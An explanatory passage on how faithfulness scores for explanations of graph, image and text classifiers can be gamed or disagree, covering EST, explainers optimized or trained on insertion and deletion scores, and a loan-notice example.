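Scores for graph explanations have a similar problem. Azzolin and colleagues show that the common ones fit a single formula:

score = average of d(output for G, output for G′), over altered graphs G′

The evaluator chooses d, the measure of change, and the set of altered graphs. These are the choices behind four sufficiency scores:

| Score | Measure of change | Alteration outside the explanation |
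|---|---|---|
| Fid− | difference in probability | delete all edges and blank all features |
| Robust Fid− | difference in probability | delete random edges |
| Unfaithfulness | Kullback–Leibler divergence | blank all features |
| Probability of sufficiency | whether the class stays the same | multiply by importance scores |

The choice of altered graphs can move a score across its whole range. For example, suppose a model outputs 1 if edge *a* is present and 0 otherwise, and the explanation leaves out *a*. The explanation gets a perfect sufficiency score if the evaluator deletes only other edges, and the worst possible score if the evaluator always deletes *a*. Azzolin and colleagues warn that a bank which certifies its own explanations could choose settings that give them high scores, so it should have to disclose those settings.

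In some settings, adding irrelevant edges to an explanation also leaves its score unchanged. Suppose nodes form a line and a one-layer network classifies the first node, so only the edge from its neighbour can matter. An explanation with just that edge has the same Fid+ as one with every edge in the line, because removing either cuts the first node off from the rest. Robust Fid+ has the same problem, since it removes the important edge with the same probability however many other edges the explanation contains.

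Azzolin and colleagues' necessity test solves this by deleting a fixed number of edges based on the average graph size in the data set. Using each graph's own size instead would distort the score. Suppose an explanation has two edges, only one of which matters, and the evaluator deletes a number of its edges equal to 10% of the edges in the whole graph. If the graph has ten edges, they delete one and remove the important edge half the time, but if it has 20, they delete both and always remove it.

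An explanation can also score perfectly and reveal nothing about what the network has learned. Some networks are injective, meaning they never give different inputs the same internal state (GIN was designed with this property in mind). In such a network, deleting any edge that the network reads changes the output, even if only slightly. A strictly sufficient explanation must include everything that affects the output, so it has to include every edge the network reads. For a task that classifies whole graphs, that is the entire graph, whatever weights the network has learned.

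The proof applies to scores that record any change in probability. An evaluator can avoid the result by tolerating small changes, or by recording only whether the class changes. The proof also doesn't apply to networks that first select a subgraph and then classify it, because the selection can depend on what the network has learned. These networks can still fail in another way.

### Explanations that only encode the answer

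*GNN Explanations that do not Explain and how to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) describes graphs that each contain red and blue nodes, one green node and one violet node. The class depends on whether blue nodes outnumber red ones. A network of the kind just described has a selector, which picks the explanation, and a classifier, which sees only that explanation. Suppose the selector counts the red and blue nodes, then picks the violet node if blue is in the majority and the green node otherwise. The classifier only has to learn that violet means "blue majority".

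This network classifies every graph correctly, but its explanations never include a red or blue node. Green and violet nodes appear in every graph, so their presence doesn't reveal the class. Instead, the selector's choice between green and violet tells the classifier which class to predict. A second network could swap green and violet and be just as accurate. Azzolin and colleagues prove that five published designs for such networks can reach the lowest possible error with explanations like these.

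The usual tests can miss the trick. Suppose a graph has six red nodes and four blue ones, so the explanation is the green node:

| Test | Nodes left besides green | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Delete edges at random | 6 red, 4 blue, 1 violet | unchanged |
| Keep only the explanation | none | unchanged, since a tie counts as "red" |
| Keep the explanation and five other nodes | 2 red, 3 blue | changed |

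Robust Fid− and SimOAR only delete edges, which don't matter in this task, so they accept every such explanation. Ordinary Fid− accepts the green ones but rejects the violet ones, because a violet node alone also counts as a tie and the prediction switches to "red".

Azzolin and colleagues propose the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), which tries many graphs between the explanation and the full input and takes the largest change:

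EST = maximum of d(output for G, output for G′), over all G′ that contain the explanation and lie within G

They tested it on networks they had deliberately trained to give misleading explanations. An extra term in the training objective pushed the importance scores of chosen irrelevant nodes towards 1 and all others towards 0. The irrelevant nodes were background pixels for handwritten digits, and a comma and a full stop for film reviews. Accuracy usually changed little. On MUTAG, for example, the accuracy of a network called GSAT fell from 80.6% to 79.6%. The same training method can also produce explanations that match human annotations while the network uses something else, so agreement with annotations doesn't rule out a misleading explanation.

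Each test could try up to 50 altered graphs per explanation, and a sufficiency test rejected the explanation if any of them changed the predicted class. Robust Fid− rejected almost none of the false explanations on the coloured graphs, as did Fid− on the film reviews and Fid+ on MUTAG. EST rejected about half or more in those cases. When the tests in one comparison tried more altered graphs, EST's rejection rate rose to about 65%, while the rates for the other scores stayed at about 17% or lower.

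Azzolin and colleagues also found such explanations without any manipulation, in networks they trained normally but tuned to give small explanations. The table shows the percentage of explanations that each test rejected.

| Network and data | Accuracy | Fid− | Robust Fid− | EST | Typical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMGNN, coloured graphs | 98.9 | 54.1 | 77.6 | 86.8 | green and violet nodes |
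| DIR, coloured graphs | 98.0 | 27.7 | 30.3 | 70.2 | green and violet nodes |
| SMGNN, digits | 86.8 | 68.9 | 95.5 | 99.5 | background |
| DIR, film reviews | 82.5 | 37.8 | 14.4 | 49.5 | punctuation and common words |
| GSAT, digits | 94.7 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 2.4 | the digit |
| GSAT, film reviews | 84.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | the whole sentence |

The last row shows a limit of EST. It tests only sufficiency, so an explanation that contains everything always passes.

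EST is also more easily affected by unfamiliar inputs than an average would be. Because it takes the maximum, one subgraph that confuses the model is enough to reject a faithful explanation. Azzolin and colleagues accept this because they consider trusting a false explanation worse than rejecting a good one. For the coloured graphs, we know from the construction that the explanations are false, but a high rejection rate on real molecules could come from false explanations or from unfamiliar subgraphs. A rejection is therefore a reason to suspect an explanation, but it doesn't prove the explanation false.

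### Optimizing the insertion curve directly

A high score can also come from the search for an explanation, even if the model wasn't built to mislead. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) builds an explainer that directly maximises the insertion score of an ordinary image classifier. It looks for five masks, each showing a set share of the photograph, that make the class score as high as possible. Each smaller mask has to fit inside the next larger one. Averaging the five masks gives a ranking of the pixels.

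They then checked whether the classifier recognised the partial images in the same way as the full photograph. Starting with the full photograph, they switched off internal channels one at a time, always choosing the one whose loss lowered the class probability most, until the probability had halved. They repeated the insertion test with those channels off and measured the share of the original score that survived. These are the results for ResNet50 on ImageNet:

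| Explainer | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Share of insertion score that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.563 | 0.139 | 0.433 |
| RISE | 0.480 | 0.125 | 0.382 |
| Optimized | 0.849 | 0.207 | 0.822 |
| Optimized with constraint | 0.590 | 0.121 | 0.422 |

The optimized explainer had by far the best insertion score, but it kept most of that score even with the channels that had supported the original prediction switched off. Zhang and McMillan call this pathway rerouting, meaning that the selected pixels lead the model to the right class by a different internal route. Switching off the same number of random channels had almost no effect for any explainer.

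Extra confidence could explain part of the result, though. Suppose there are two classes and the right one has a logit lead of 2 on the photograph, which is a probability of 0.88. If switching off the channels reduces the lead by 2.3, the probability falls to 0.43, about half its original value. If the lead is 6 on an optimized image, the same reduction lowers the probability only from 0.998 to 0.98. The optimized image would keep nearly all of its score even if it depended on the same channels.

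Two other checks support the rerouting account. In the last block of ResNet50, the model's activations on the optimized images had a cosine similarity of 0.59 to those on the full photograph, compared with 0.71 for Grad-CAM++. This is weak evidence by itself, since integrated gradients had an even lower similarity, 0.49, and a poor insertion score. Zhang and McMillan also gave their optimizer a completely black image and a target class. It got the classifier to predict that class in 93% to 100% of cases, depending on the network. There was nothing in the image to explain, so the optimizer must have created the evidence through the masks.

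The constraint in the last row of the table blocks any search step that would move an internal activation further from its value on the full photograph. This reduced success on black images to 0.1% for ResNet50, and the insertion score was still slightly higher than any standard explainer's in the comparison. The constraint assumes that a good explanation should reproduce the original internal state, which no partial image can do completely. The channel test also puts the model into states that may never arise naturally. The equivalent test for a vision transformer didn't distinguish the unconstrained optimizer from two established explainers.

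For ResNet50, the optimized explainer had the worst ordinary deletion score in the comparison, so an evaluator who looked at both curves would have had another reason to doubt the ranking. This check is weaker if an explainer optimizes both.

### Explainers trained on the test

*Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network to rank pixels in an order that gets good deletion and insertion scores. Training needs a score that responds smoothly to small changes, but a ranking changes only when two pixels swap places. The paper therefore replaces exact ranks with fractional ones. A pixel might count as 70% first and 30% second, so each removal step hides it partially, and training can adjust the fractions gradually. After training, the network can explain a new image in one pass, whereas an earlier method, Metric-Driven Attributions, optimizes the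 same scores separately for every image.

A good score is evidence for an explainer only if the explainer could easily have failed the test. If it was trained on the score, a good result mainly shows that the training worked. This is a problem because deletion and insertion scores depend on more than faithfulness. They also depend on the filler, the shape of the removed regions and the model's reaction to strange images, and training can raise the score through any of these without making the explanations more faithful. Testing on new photographs doesn't solve the problem, because a trick that works on one set may work on another.

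During training, Schinagl and colleagues rank regions instead of single pixels and vary the size of the regions, partly to stop the network from finding pixel-level shortcuts. This makes some shortcuts harder to exploit, but the training and the test still use the same definition of removal. A test that played no part in the training, such as a task with planted answers, would be more convincing. Such tests may become harder to find if explainers train on many scores. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) mentions an explainer called DeepFaith that trains on ten.

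### Different scores can answer different questions

Optimizing several scores together also assumes that they measure the same thing. Suppose a model gives the review "Brilliant and never dull" a 0.90 probability of being positive. One explanation highlights the word "brilliant" and another highlights "never".

| Explanation | Output without the word | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Output on the word alone | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
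|---|---|---|---|---|
| "brilliant" | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| "never" | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

"Never" scores better on comprehensiveness because the prediction depends more on it. Without it, the review reads "Brilliant and dull". "Brilliant" scores better on sufficiency because it is clearly positive by itself, while "never" alone could belong to any review. The model gives sensible outputs for all four reduced texts, so neither measurement error nor an odd reaction to unfamiliar text causes the two scores to disagree.

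The reversal can happen even when no word cancels another. Shanklin and colleagues construct a four-feature model in which adding a feature never lowers the output. Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third score, which measures how well the importance values predict changes in output, each rank a different explanation first.

They describe an evaluation as three choices:

- the comparisons, meaning which altered inputs the model receives;
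- the assessment, meaning which response counts in the explanation's favour;
- the aggregation, meaning how the results combine into one number.

In the review example, both the comparisons and the assessment differ, but a difference in aggregation alone can matter just as much. If one of 50 altered graphs changes the predicted class, the average change is 2%, while the maximum, which EST uses, indicates a complete failure.

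Shanklin and colleagues distinguish three reasons scores may disagree. People may have different ideas of what faithfulness is, they may share an idea but define it precisely in different ways, or they may measure the same precise quantity with different amounts of error. They argue that the second reason best explains the differences among the eight scores they analyse. A list of important words doesn't specify whether the words are meant to be necessary, sufficient or merely ranked in the right order, so an evaluator has to decide which claim to test and justify the choice.

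Not every disagreement comes from a difference of purpose. When Tomsett and colleagues changed the replacement colour, the ranking of the explainers changed, though few people who look at a heatmap want to know about one particular colour. Shanklin and colleagues accept that the choice of replacement can reflect a difference of purpose or be a problem with the measurement. If an engineer wants to know how a classifier handles a camera with dead pixels, black pixels are part of the question. If the engineer wants to know what information the classifier uses in ordinary photographs, black pixels may just be a poor way to measure it.

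Their main case concerns loans. A US lender that refuses credit must state its principal reasons, and researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a way to select them. Their method compares the applicant with an approved one, uses Shapley values to divide the difference in score among factors such as credit history, and names the factors with the largest shares.

The official interpretation of the law suggests, as one option, comparing the applicant with people at or slightly above the passing score. This supports using a reference applicant who barely qualified. The bank's method allows that, but its published example uses a profile well above average on every factor.

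The method's treatment of factors that act together is harder to justify. Suppose a short credit history and high use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only in combination. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The method assigns 2 to each of the joint factors, so a notice listing the two largest contributions would include only late payments and inquiries. But correcting either joint factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the record of credit use contained an error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

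Ranking each factor by the effect of changing it alone would fix this case but fail in another. If either of two factors is enough to trigger a penalty and the applicant has both, changing only one doesn't remove the penalty, so neither would appear in the notice. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purpose of the notices supports a particular kind of reference applicant but doesn't settle how to divide joint effects among the factors.
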